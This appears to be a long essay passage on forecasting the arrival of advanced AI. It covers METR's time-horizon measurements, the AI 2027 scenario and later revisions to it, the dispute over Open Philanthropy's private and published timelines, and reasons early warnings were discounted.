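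A 50 percent horizon describes average success across tasks of that length, and results on individual tasks can differ widely. GPT-5's horizon was 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, METR found that it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Horizons at 80 percent success are four to six times shorter than those at 50 percent.

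The human times also come from people who are new to the code. When METR tried the method on its own software, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix problems as the staff who maintained it. A task that takes a contractor two hours might therefore take a maintainer 7 to 24 minutes. The models' results matched the contractors' times better than the maintainers'. Models did worse on messier tasks than on cleaner ones of the same length, but improved at a similar rate on both.

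### From a doubling time to a date

Kwa and colleagues estimated when AI could do software tasks that take a person a month, or 167 working hours. That is about 91 times o3's horizon of 110 minutes, so reaching it would take 6.5 doublings. At 207 days per doubling, a model with a one-month horizon would appear 3.7 years after o3, around the end of 2028. The paper's own central estimate is later, in mid-2029, because o3 was already above the long-run trend.

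The paper also found faster improvement among models from 2024, with the length of tasks they could complete doubling every 143 days. The table applies both rates to three possible requirements, starting from o3.

| Horizon needed, at 50% success | Doublings | Date at 207 days per doubling | Date at 143 days per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month of work | 6.5 | end of 2028 | late 2027 |
| One year | 10.1 | early 2031 | spring 2029 |
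| Three years | 11.7 | late 2031 | late 2029 |

The dates span four years, and changing the requirement shifts them about as much as changing the rate. Requiring 80 percent success would add 14 to 18 months at the slower rate.

Nobody knows how long a horizon these forecasts should require. Kwa and colleagues chose a month partly because new employees often start to be useful after about that long, so an AI with that horizon might be able to learn a job as they do. At the start of 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo thought an Automated Coder would need a horizon of three years at 80 percent success. An Automated Coder is an AI that a company would rather keep than all its software engineers.

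Ajeya Cotra, who by then worked at METR, suggested in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* that a much shorter task length might be enough. A one-hour debugging job is hard to divide among several people, but most projects that take months consist of smaller jobs. If AI agents could reliably do 80-hour tasks, some might manage a project while others did the pieces. Cotra doubted that this would work completely, because dividing a six-month project so cleanly might itself be a two-month task.

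The straight line is also an assumption. An AI that could do any task a person can, however long, would have an infinite horizon, which steady doubling never reaches. Some forecasters therefore expect each doubling to take less time than the one before, which can make the predicted date years earlier.

### Later, then earlier

*AI 2027* came out in April 2025, two weeks after METR introduced the time horizon. Its title gave the year its authors considered most likely, though their median forecasts were later. They wrote the scenario in stages, discarded a complete first version, and drew on about 25 role-playing exercises and comments from more than a hundred people.

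The next few months made such early dates look less likely. Ryan Greenblatt, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, had thought that heavy spending on reinforcement learning might give models an eight-hour horizon by the summer. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August, had a horizon of a little over two hours. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5* (2025), Greenblatt concluded that progress had been only somewhat faster than the old trend, without any large jumps, and he lowered his probability that AI research would be fully automated within a few years. Kokotajlo also moved his dates later during 2025.

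On 14 January 2026, when the longest horizon METR had measured was about five hours, Cotra forecast that the record would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. The long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours, but she went higher because recent progress might have been faster. She put a 60 percent chance on a result between 15 and 40 hours.

In February METR estimated that Anthropic's new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had a horizon of about 12 hours. The test had few tasks that long, so the 95 percent confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. But the model solved, at least once, 14 of the 19 tasks that METR thought would take a person more than eight hours. By early March Cotra considered the January forecast much too conservative and guessed that the horizon would exceed 100 hours by December.

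The AI Futures Project made a similar change in April. After METR published an improved set of tasks and more results, Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the horizon's doubling time from five and a half months to four, and Eli Lifland cut his from five and a half to four and a half. Opus 4.6 also impressed Kokotajlo enough that he reduced the horizon required for an Automated Coder from three years to one. At four months per doubling, that reduction alone would bring the date forward by about six months, even with no improvement in the models.

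By August the group wanted to depend less on horizons. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote that it was unclear whether any finite horizon corresponded to an Automated Coder. They added two methods, one based on AI companies' revenue and one on how much AI speeds up programmers.

The second method takes the factor by which AI speeds up programmers, subtracts one, and assumes the result keeps doubling at a steady rate. Kokotajlo's median estimates were that AI made programmers twice as fast, that the result doubled every five months, and that an Automated Coder would correspond to a speed-up of 20. The result would then have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028.

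This calculation is very sensitive to the first number, the speed-up from AI. A METR study measured a speed-up of between 1.04 and 1.2, but METR thought this was too low because developers who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. Anthropic's staff estimated their own speed-up at about 4. The same formula gives spring 2030 for a speed-up of 1.04 and autumn 2027 for a speed-up of 4. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Brendan Halstead were encouraged that all three methods gave similar dates, but each method requires its users to estimate some of the inputs.

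| Forecast made | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | Automated Coder | late 2029 | early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

Between January and August, Kokotajlo's date for the Automated Coder moved two years earlier, a drift of about −3.4 years per year. Lifland's drift was almost the same, but his dates were about two years later throughout. Their ranges differed even more than their medians. In August, Kokotajlo gave a 90 percent chance of an Automated Coder by April 2030, while Lifland did not reach 90 percent until 2070.

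The last row concerns a more demanding milestone, so it can't be treated as a continuation of the drift. A Superhuman AI Researcher is AI that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without any AI. In August even Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, had given only a 50% chance of this before 2029.

### How AI 2027 scored

In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo scored real progress at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace, meaning that developments that took 13 months in the scenario took about 20 in reality. By August, they put the real pace at 70 to 90 percent of the scenario's.

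AI 2027 predicted that the record score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, would rise from 72 to 85 percent by the middle of 2025, but it reached only 74.5 percent. OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead of the scenario, at about $20 billion a year against a predicted $18 billion, while its valuation reached $500 billion about four months later than predicted.

The score for the time horizon forecast depends on which version is graded. Lifland and Kokotajlo found that the 80 percent horizon had grown at 66 percent of the pace shown in the graph they had published with *AI 2027*, but that graph contained an error. Compared with a typical run of the model behind the graph, the horizon had grown at 104 percent of the predicted pace. Readers in 2025 could see only the graph, so a fair score for the public forecast has to use the 66 percent figure.

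At 65 percent of the scenario's speed, the period from full automation of coding to superintelligence, which takes up 2027 in the story, would have run from late 2027 to mid-2029. Allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff moved it to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. By this estimate, a reader who took the title literally in 2025 would have been a year or two too early.

### METR's findings of November 2026

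By spring 2026 METR's tasks had become too easy to measure the best models. METR called even the expanded set nearly saturated in its *Progress Report* (2026), and from May it warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In November it published results on longer and more varied tasks. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found that horizons were now doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing tenfold in a year. The best public models had horizons of up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers.

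Models did less well on work that needs judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. Developers can train a model by reward most easily when a computer can check the answer, and a computer can't check a choice of research direction in this way.

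Two weeks earlier, METR had reported on progress inside Anthropic. METR staff spent eleven weeks there, interviewed about fifteen employees and examined data on unreleased models. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main public evidence was an index that combines many benchmarks. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the index grew at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

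METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, and that it found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year.

The AI Futures Project used this to make a new forecast within a week. If AI accounts for 80 percent of the 0.9 increase in the pace of progress, it has raised that pace to about 1.7 times the old rate. Lifland and colleagues noted that this put AI's contribution five months ahead of *AI 2027*, even though most other measures had been behind the scenario. Such a speed-up by November was very unlikely in their August models, with a probability of less than 4 percent even in Kokotajlo's version.

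They then tried several ways of extending the new figures. A straight-line extrapolation of AI's skill at choosing research directions gave July or September 2027 for a Superhuman AI Researcher. Extending the share of research tasks that Anthropic had automated gave late 2027, and extending its employees' estimates of how much AI helped them gave mid-2028. When the group kept only the runs of its full model that matched METR's estimate, the median was February 2027. These results led everyone in the group to move their forecasts to 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown. Most of these methods rely on data about one company, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it may seem.

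METR's result surprised other specialists too. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. Mowshowitz was less surprised because Anthropic's staff had been publicly saying much the same.

### Reasons for doubt

Outsiders cannot check the most important evidence for the speed-up at Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions, but readers have to trust its judgement of the redacted evidence, much of which METR said had more than one plausible interpretation.

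The public figures are also consistent with a much smaller effect. Estimates of the index's growth ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace, depending on the method of analysis, and the estimate that included models from all developers was 1.4 times. If 80 percent of that smaller increase were due to AI, its contribution would be a factor of about 1.3 instead of 1.7. Epoch AI also looked for an acceleration across the industry and found it mainly in programming and mathematics.

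Google DeepMind, by contrast, reported in October 2026 that its AI progress had not sped up significantly, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). AI wrote most of its production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes. An internal index of its models' abilities had risen at a steady rate, and the company attributed its newest model's unusually high score to more compute and investment. The two companies could both be right if Anthropic has automated more of its research. DeepMind's position became less clear at the end of November, when Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of its leaders, told an interviewer that AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in recent gains.

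The writer Ramez Naam disputed the horizon estimates. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares an estimated horizon of 26.7 hours for the best models at 80 percent success with data on real research tasks inside OpenAI and Google. Naam calculated that the equivalent real-world horizons were about 12 minutes and 9 minutes, or 133 and 177 times shorter.

That comparison probably exaggerates the gap. The 26.7 hours came from converting another benchmark index into a horizon, whereas METR measured 27 hours at only 50 percent success. If 80 percent horizons are still four to six times shorter, the gap with OpenAI's figure is closer to 20- to 35-fold. The gap is smaller at 50 percent success. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) reports that in October its agents completed, unaided, about 46 percent of research tasks that would take a person two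 to four hours. That implies a 50 percent horizon of between two and three hours, roughly a tenth of METR's figure. Some of the tasks staff give agents may also be impossible, which would lower the 80 percent horizon most. Even so, a tenfold gap supports METR's warning that its test tasks are cleaner than paid work.

The estimates for individual models are also uncertain. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for errors in the human completion times. A consistent error as large as the typical difference between two people would lengthen or shorten every horizon by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time, however, changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis, because an error that affects all models equally moves the whole trend line without changing its slope. The slope could still be biased if METR gave its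 harder tasks to better programmers, which would make those tasks look shorter than they are.

Equal steps on the scale may not be equally difficult either. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) estimated how hard each of 228 tasks was for 26 AI systems, without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. They found that difficulty hardly rose between tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take 30. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Models passed through the easy stretch before 2025, so the scale exaggerated their improvement in those years, but later gains are harder to attribute to it.

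### Which trend to continue

Starting from o3's horizon of 110 minutes, the 2025 paper's slower rate, a doubling every 207 days, would have produced a horizon of about 13 hours by 20 November 2026, and its faster rate, a doubling every 143 days, about 31 hours. METR measured up to 27 hours on its new tasks. The tasks had changed, and 13 and 27 hours differ by less than the possible error, a factor of 2.3, so this comparison alone cannot show which rate was right. The measured doubling time of 3.6 months, or about 110 days, also supports the faster rate.

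In 2025 the faster trend looked less reliable than the slower one. Kwa and colleagues had little confidence in it because it rested on only seven leading models, while the slower trend covered six years. It was also reasonable to expect the slower rate to return, because companies had been increasing their spending on reinforcement learning from a small base and could not keep multiplying it so quickly once it made up a large share of their budgets. But forecasters who gave weight to the slower rate, including Todd, underestimated progress.

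Cotra's forecasts illustrate the risk of overcorrecting. Her January estimate of 24 hours looked far too low by March, but it is close to the 27 hours that METR measured in November, and her revised estimate of more than 100 hours now looks too high. METR's newer tasks may be harder than the ones she had in mind, and the year has a few weeks left. But she revised her forecast because of one model, whose confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours included her January estimate.

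Extending the trend worked best for predicting the quantity METR was measuring, one or two years ahead. It was much less useful for predicting when AI would replace programmers or researchers, because that also depends on the task length required, and Kokotajlo's estimate of that length changed by a factor of three in a few months. Kwa and colleagues had said that automated research could make the trend steeper, but nobody could tell from the trend itself that AI would speed up its own development as much as METR now thinks it has.

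## Private beliefs, funding decisions and what was said in public

Surveys, tournaments and published models include only the forecasts people were willing to put in writing. Some people who worked on AI risk now say that they or their colleagues privately expected advanced AI much sooner than published forecasts from the time indicated. If they are right, the published record undercounts the people who foresaw rapid progress. But a forecast shared with a few friends could not warn anyone else, and many of these accounts come from people defending their own past decisions.

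### A public number with private reasons

In 2016 Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work since renamed Coefficient Giving, was about to make the risks of advanced AI a priority. Karnofsky (2016) set out the forecast behind that decision in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, giving transformative AI at least a 10 percent chance of arriving by 2036. Helen Toner remembered this long post as a bold argument for short timelines.

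Karnofsky was only fairly confident that a thorough investigation would put the probability at 10 percent or more, but highly confident that it would be at least 1 percent. He gave surveys little weight because he thought people had answered them without much thought, and he learned little from hardware trends. He relied mostly on long discussions with three researchers who were his friends: Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt. With three others, they had been drafting a list of "core open problems", kinds of reasoning that people could do but machines could not. The list did not look very long, several problems might share a solution, and none clearly required decades of trial and error. Karnofsky concluded that perhaps one to three more breakthroughs as general as deep learning might be enough. For comparison, he gave meat grown from stem cells at most a 5 percent chance of competing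 with ordinary meat within the same twenty years.

Karnofsky had not published the list, and the other AI researchers he consulted had spoken in confidence. Readers in 2016 therefore had a date, a probability and an outline of the argument, but could not check its most important part. Karnofsky acknowledged this and said he did not expect the post to convince many people. He also warned that his advisers were junior and unrepresentative. Open Philanthropy later repeated the figure in a short note, calling the view "very contentious".

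### Eight dates from Oxford

Toby Ord ran a private exercise in 2017 at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which studied large-scale risks under Nick Bostrom. Each participant drew a curve showing the probability that AGI would exist by each future year, without seeing anyone else's. Ord published the results eight years later, in the discussion under Yudkowsky's *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* (2025). The eight curves reached 50 percent in 2024, 2032, 2034, 2034, 2034, 2035, 2054 and 2079.

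The median of these dates is 2034, and leaving out any one of the eight people would not change it. Ord was one of those who chose 2034. Bostrom did not take part.

The institute's staff published much later dates that year, though they were reporting other people's opinions. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017), three of whose five authors worked at the institute, presented the 2016 survey of AI researchers. Their pooled forecast gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2061, 27 years after the staff's own median. The institute also helped with a 2017 report for Finland's foreign ministry, which quoted a date of 2040 from an earlier survey and warned that the survey's sample was small. Neither publication mentioned that most of a group of the institute's well-known staff expected AGI by about 2035.

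Ord thinks the eight dates have held up well. Since AGI has not arrived, he can only mean that most of them are close to what informed people now predict. His own median in 2026 was 2038, but that was for transformative AI, which may be harder to achieve than the AGI he had in mind in 2017.

This is the best evidence of private belief from the period. Ord worked from curves drawn at the time, and he included the two late dates even though they did not help his case. But he did not say how he chose the participants or defined AGI, and he was answering a charge against people like himself. William MacAskill, a philosopher and a founder of the effective altruism movement, remembered Ord's median from 2017 as 15 years, when it was 17. The error is small, but most of the other evidence depends entirely on memories that are just as old.

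### The scare of 2017

MacAskill mentioned "the Great AI Timelines Scare of 2017" in his comment, and another reader asked what it was. As MacAskill remembers it, a couple of leading machine-learning researchers who worked on AI safety had begun arguing that AGI might be five years away. DeepMind's Go programs had already alarmed people. Many others, including close advisers to Open Philanthropy's staff, expected AGI in 10 to 20 years.

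Five years from 2017 was 2022. ChatGPT came out late that year, but AGI did not arrive. MacAskill considers the researchers insightful for expecting progress to come mainly from scaling up existing methods, but he thinks their date was much too early. If they had published their argument in 2017, it would have been an excellent forecast of how AI would progress, three years before Gwern Branwen's essay on scaling. MacAskill did not name them or cite anything they wrote, so nobody can check how specific they were.

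In 2017 Yudkowsky's institute, MIRI, told its supporters that its senior staff now considered shorter timelines more likely than they had before. It gave few figures, but said that research staff on average put a "moderately higher" probability on AGI before 2035 than they had a year or two earlier. MIRI also thought it quite likely that AGI would not exist by then.

### Why people asked for confidentiality

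A commenter on the LessWrong copy of Yudkowsky's post described a private talk that about two people gave in 2018. The commenter believed that Open Philanthropy worked closely with them or regarded them as senior advisers on AI. The speakers wanted to take short timelines seriously but insisted that the audience keep this confidential, because they feared that speaking openly would convince others that AI was important enough to get involved in, but not that it was dangerous.

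The fear was that an investor who heard that AI might soon be immensely powerful and very dangerous might act only on the first part and fund another AI company. No one can test whether a few frank forecasts in 2018 would have had that effect. Companies did rush to build large models after ChatGPT, but they were responding to a popular product.

The commenter did not name the speakers, give the dates they had in mind or quote anything they said. The account is one person's memory, seven years later, of an event whose rules forbid corroboration. It is plausible mainly because people had complained about the same practice much earlier. In 2019 one critic wrote that well-informed people at several organisations explicitly advised against sharing information about timelines. According to the critic, researchers who had argued in the open for a decade were now hiding the belief that most influenced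 their plans, and the result was like a herd running from a jaguar that only the leaders had seen. Others defended the secrecy by comparing it to physicists keeping quiet about whether an atomic bomb was possible.

Secrecy also makes private beliefs harder to weigh as evidence. If thirty people expected AGI soon because they trusted the same two colleagues, their beliefs amounted to about two independent judgements.

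The commenter on the 2018 talk wished that people would publish hashes of beliefs they could not reveal. A hash is a short code computed from a text. Nobody can work out a long text from its hash, but once the writer releases the text, anyone can recompute the hash and confirm that the text has not changed. A forecaster who posted a hash in 2018 could release the forecast today and prove it was written by then. Someone could still post hashes of ten different forecasts and later reveal only the best, so readers would also need to know how many the person had posted.

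### The charge against Open Philanthropy

In his post of 20 December 2025, Yudkowsky said he had been telling people in private that Open Philanthropy and the effective altruists around Oxford had expected AGI far too late and underestimated the danger, and that these beliefs had controlled grants and crowded out better views in public. He wanted insiders to correct him if he was wrong. His main example was Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report, which had a median forecast of about thirty years. He also recalled Open Philanthropy staff telling him in person that the report was representative of the views that MIRI's chances of funding would depend on.

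Yudkowsky set a demanding test for contrary evidence. Staff who had only argued for earlier dates inside Open Philanthropy did not count. He wanted evidence that, before ChatGPT, people with such views had controlled substantial sums, or that Open Philanthropy had put its reputation behind them. He excluded anything later because ChatGPT had changed which opinions lost people respect. He suspected that Open Philanthropy had settled on whatever beliefs drew the least contempt from the people it cared about, so its later views could not show how it had formed the earlier ones.

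Yudkowsky also refused to count statements such as Karnofsky's 10 percent by 2036, and explained why with an analogy. Someone on a sinking ship is shouting at passengers to get to the lifeboats, and a few are starting to listen. Then a man in a much more expensive suit announces that, in his expert opinion, there is a 10 percent chance of the ship taking on enough water to sink as early as next week. Yudkowsky thought such statements do harm because they replace an urgent warning with a milder, respectable one.

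The story assumes that the passengers were starting to listen and that the ship was certainly sinking. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research replied that the man in the suit was also one of the main people preparing for an early sinking. titotal pointed out that nobody can yet call anyone's predicted dates for AGI bad, because AGI has not arrived.

### What the funder's defenders said

One defender, who had worked at a research centre that Open Philanthropy funded, largely conceded the point about beliefs. The commenter agreed that in about 2020 the organisation's view, if it had one, was a median of roughly thirty years, but disagreed about how much that mattered.

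Shlegeris argued that a funder's median forecast of when AI will arrive is a poor guide to its grants. For example, a funder might give AI a 20 percent chance of arriving within fifteen years, and think a dollar spent now would do five times as much good in that case because there would be little time for anyone else to help. The early case then contributes 0.2 × 5 = 1 unit of expected benefit, and the later cases contribute 0.8 × 1 = 0.8. The funder should design most of its grants for an early arrival, even though it thinks a late one is much more likely. Shlegeris believed that most of Open Philanthropy's AI safety money had targeted scenarios in which AI arrived sooner and was more dangerous than the organization expected on average, and that many of its staff had median forecasts of under thirty years.

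The 2016 post supports part of this. Karnofsky wrote that he would not have given AI such high priority without the 10 percent estimate, so the chance of an early arrival did affect the budget. The only evidence for the rest is Shlegeris's impression, which he admitted he did not know how to measure. Open Philanthropy publishes its grants, so someone could try to sort them by the kind of scenario they were meant for, but nobody in the discussion did.

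Karnofsky, who oversaw the AI work from 2016 to 2022, replied that he had spent significant time asking what Open Philanthropy should do if only ten, five or three years remained. He said a 10 to 50 percent chance by 2036 had felt like plenty of reason for urgency. He also thought that following the people with the shortest timelines would often have led to worse decisions, because many of them wanted more money for technical research and less for policy, or wanted to give as much as possible to anyone who could plausibly use it.

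His published numbers are easier to check. In late 2021 he put the chance of transformative AI at 10 percent or more by 2036, 50 percent by 2060 and two in three by 2100. By December 2025 he thought it more likely than not by about 2031. His date had moved 29 years earlier in four years, a drift of about −7 years per year. He accepted that readers might call his earlier dates bad, depending on how foreseeable they thought the change was. He also said that Daniel Kokotajlo had been more correct in an exchange they both took part in.

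Yudkowsky objected that when a funder tells researchers that AI is probably many years off but pays them to write papers just in case, the papers tend to do more harm than good. The former grantee remembered Open Philanthropy trying to avoid influencing researchers in this way. A staff member had once refused to reveal a belief for fear that grantees would adjust their views to match. This was a different motive for secrecy from the one at the 2018 talk, and the secrecy frustrated the researchers, who wanted to argue.

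### Did it promote late dates?

The documents support Yudkowsky more strongly on publicity. Before ChatGPT, the best-known forecasts from Open Philanthropy had medians of 2050 or later, and Shlegeris conceded that encouraging people to plan for an earlier date was not the same as endorsing one. But "promoted" is too strong for Cotra's report, since she had asked readers not to share its charts widely.

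Tom Davidson's model, which pointed to earlier dates than Cotra's, came out two months after ChatGPT. There is a good argument that Open Philanthropy had not deliberately held it back until such views were respectable. Someone who had done much of the engineering for it said that the basic argument was in a spreadsheet by December 2021, and that Davidson spent the next year adding features and answering criticism. Another commenter doubted that a large, cautious organisation could have noticed the change in opinion, reversed its policy and polished a long report in two months. But the spreadsheet's date also means that Open Philanthropy's staff had a model with earlier dates for about a year before the public saw it.

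Yudkowsky suspected that outside forecasters had been telling Open Philanthropy what it wanted to hear. But Cotra had forecast billion-dollar training runs by 2025, while the superforecasters of 2022 expected the largest run of 2024 to cost $35 million. Forecasters trying to please Open Philanthropy would have given much higher numbers. Yudkowsky partly accepted this. He also complained that Open Philanthropy had held a contest for criticisms of its views and given all the money to entries arguing for later dates or lower risk. But the cryptocurrency exchange FTX had started that contest, and Open Philanthropy held it after FTX collapsed in November 2022, in the period that Yudkowsky himself had ruled out.

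The table separates what people published at the time from what they or others reported later.

| Year of forecast | Whose forecast | Date | Public at the time? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Karnofsky | at least 10% by 2036 | Yes | His post |
| 2017 | Eight staff in Oxford | median 2034 | No | Ord's records, reported in 2025 |
| 2017 | A couple of AI safety researchers | about 2022 | Unclear | MacAskill's memory |
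| 2017 | Many others, including Open Philanthropy's advisers | 2027 to 2037 | Unclear | MacAskill's memory |
| 2018 | Speakers at a private talk | "short", no year given | No | One listener's memory |
| 2020 | Cotra | median about 2050 | Yes | Her report |
| 2021 | Karnofsky | 50% by 2060 | Yes | His published estimates |

All the medians before 2040 come from accounts written in 2025, when people could be proud of having expected AGI early. Someone who had privately expected it in 2090 had little reason to say so in that discussion. Yudkowsky had an interest too, since MIRI had wanted more money from Open Philanthropy than it got. According to one commenter, Open Philanthropy wrote in its account of an early grant to MIRI that it had considered between $500,000 and $1.5 million and had chosen the lowest figure partly because of the signal a larger grant would send.

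### Money, bets and careers

How people used their money and time might show what they believed without relying on their memories. One commenter said that Open Philanthropy's advisers had earned unusually large returns by betting on faster AI progress than the markets expected, but gave no names, amounts or dates. Even a documented profit would be weak evidence that the advisers expected AGI soon, because someone who expected useful chatbots in 2023 and AGI in 2070 could have bought the same shares.

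Open Philanthropy's best-known investment in AI was a grant to OpenAI, which Dwarkesh Podcast's *Holden Karnofsky — History's most important century* describes as $30 million in 2016, though a commenter on Yudkowsky's post dates it to 2017. The grant doesn't by itself show how soon Open Philanthropy expected AGI. A funder that expected AGI within fifteen years would have wanted influence over a leading laboratory, but so might one that expected it in forty years and thought the laboratory's early habits would last.

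The careers of Karnofsky's advisers fit an expectation of fast progress better. Amodei and Olah both joined OpenAI and in 2021 helped found Anthropic, while Steinhardt became a professor at Berkeley and commissioned AI forecasts, which Open Philanthropy funded. Few people would start a company to build advanced AI if they were sure it was fifty years away. But Amodei and Olah could still have done so if their median forecast was twenty years, or if they thought the nearer products would be valuable. Their moves also partly support the reason for secrecy in 2018, since believing that powerful AI was near, and even that it was dangerous, did not stop people from building it.

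Bets have dates and terms, so they should be the clearest evidence of what someone believes, but they can go out of date quickly. *Updating my AI timelines* is by someone who had offered to bet against people with short timelines, and whom others had begun to see as "a long AI timelines guy". A few months after the offer, in the same year, the writer announced a substantial move towards earlier dates.

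In March 2016 Yudkowsky wrote that he could not name a year for AGI, but that judging by his actions he seemed to be planning for a horizon of 8 to 40 years, or 2024 to 2056. That range includes both the date that Ord and his colleagues chose in private and the one that Cotra later published.

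## Why early warnings were discounted

Several of the best early warnings were public, including Shane Legg's forecast in 2009, Holden Karnofsky's in 2016 and Daniel Kokotajlo's in 2021, so secrecy can't be the main reason they had little effect. AI researchers as a group hardly changed their own predicted dates between 2016 and the summer of 2022. Some doubters had arguments against an early date. Others may have adopted the views of people around them, misunderstood what forecasters had said, or distrusted whoever was speaking.

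### "They said that last time"

The most common argument is that earlier forecasts of AI failed, so new ones must be wrong too. The forecasts that the field's founders made in the 1960s did fail. But an old failure counts against a new forecast only if the reasoning behind the new one would also have led people to predict success back then.

Suppose someone in 2000 is weighing two views. One is that human-level AI needs more computing power than anybody had in the twentieth century. The other is that AI always recedes, however hard people work on it. If the first view is right, failure before 2000 was about 95 percent likely, since somebody might have found a shortcut. If the second is right, failure was certain. A person who began with 30 percent belief in the first view and 70 percent in the second should now give the first a probability of

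(0.30 × 0.95) ÷ (0.30 × 0.95 + 0.70 × 1) = 0.29

Four decades without advanced AI lower confidence in the optimist's view only from 30 percent to about 29, because that outcome was likely under both views. Confidence would fall much further if the optimist's view had given AI a good chance of arriving by 2000.

| Chance of failure before 2000, if the optimist's view was right | Belief in that view after the failure, starting from 30% |
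|---|---|
| 95% | 29% |
| 50% | 18% |
| 20% | 8% |
| 5% | 2% |

Past failure is a strong reason for doubt when the same people make the same promise again by the same method. Around 2001, Eliezer Yudkowsky's institute expected its own AI to surpass humans by 2020. That forecast gave good reason to distrust any later date based on the same plan, but little reason to distrust Legg, who reasoned from trends in computing power and thought AGI unlikely before 2018.

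Scott Alexander illustrated the mistake with a story about someone trying an untested drug. A friend warns that 100 mg may not be safe, then says the same about 250 mg and 500 mg, and each time nothing happens. The drug-taker decides that the friend is a fraud, takes 1,000 mg and dies. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten objected that Alexander had started from the wish to excuse failed predictions about AI and worked backwards, which may be true but doesn't affect the story's logic.

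A better objection is that someone who only ever says "maybe this time" can never be wrong. Stating probabilities makes the forecasts testable. If a forecaster gives AI an even chance of arriving in each of five successive periods, then by those odds there is only a 3 percent chance that it arrives in none of them, and listeners should lose patience if that happens. If the forecaster says 10 percent each time, the chance is 59 percent, so five periods without AI prove very little.

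Self-driving cars are a closer comparison than the AI of the 1960s. In *What if AI timelines are too aggressive?*, Lee (2025) wrote that the mood of the AI industry reminded him of the self-driving industry in 2018. In May of that year, Fiat Chrysler announced that Waymo would buy up to 62,000 minivans for its driverless fleet. Lee was excited. He had started covering self-driving cars a year earlier because he thought large-scale service was close. At the end of 2024, driverless cars still provided well under 1 percent of American ride-hailing trips.

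This comparison is fairer because self-driving cars also relied on deep learning, and their makers also had investors to impress. But it is a single case, and the technology did arrive, though years late. A chatbot that makes mistakes can also find customers much sooner than a car that does. The case supports adding several years to a company's forecast but gives little reason to ignore it.

### The smoke-filled room

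In his October 2017 essay "There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence", Yudkowsky blamed social pressure as well as bad arguments. He began with an experiment from *Group Inhibition of Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (1968), in which Latané and Darley asked students to fill in a questionnaire and piped something that looked like smoke into the room through a vent.

Of the students who were alone, 75 percent reported the smoke. If each student in a group of three had been just as likely to report it, at least one would have done so in 98 percent of groups (1 − 0.25³). Someone reported it in only three of the eight groups, and only one of those 24 students did so within the first four minutes. Of the students who each sat with two actors who ignored the smoke, 10 percent reported it.

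Yudkowsky thought early warnings were discounted because nobody wants to look frightened of something harmless. People try to appear calm while they check how others are reacting, and the others appear calm for the same reason. A fire alarm lets people leave without looking foolish because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, even though most alarms are false and smoke under a door is stronger evidence of fire. He predicted that there would be no such signal for AGI before AGI itself arrived. Some experts would treat each new achievement as a warning sign, others would explain it away, and people who waited for agreement before acting would wait until it was too late.

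He also thought that researchers were badly placed to notice how close AGI was. In his view, they said it was decades away because they didn't know how to build it, found their work hard, and saw every day how stupid their programs were. All three would remain true until shortly before someone succeeded. He estimated that one student could do in a week almost anything the entire field could do with neural networks five years earlier, so the difficulty of current work was weak evidence of how hard the next decade's work would be.

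Yudkowsky recalled a conference panel at which most of the famous researchers on stage agreed that AGI was very far off. He asked them to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two answered. One said that no robot would put away the dishes from a dishwasher without breaking any. The other chose Winograd schemas, sentences where a reader needs common sense to tell what a pronoun refers to. Programs then got 50 to 60 percent of these right, and the panellist was confident they would not reach 80 or 90 percent. Within months, a new method scored up to about 70 percent.

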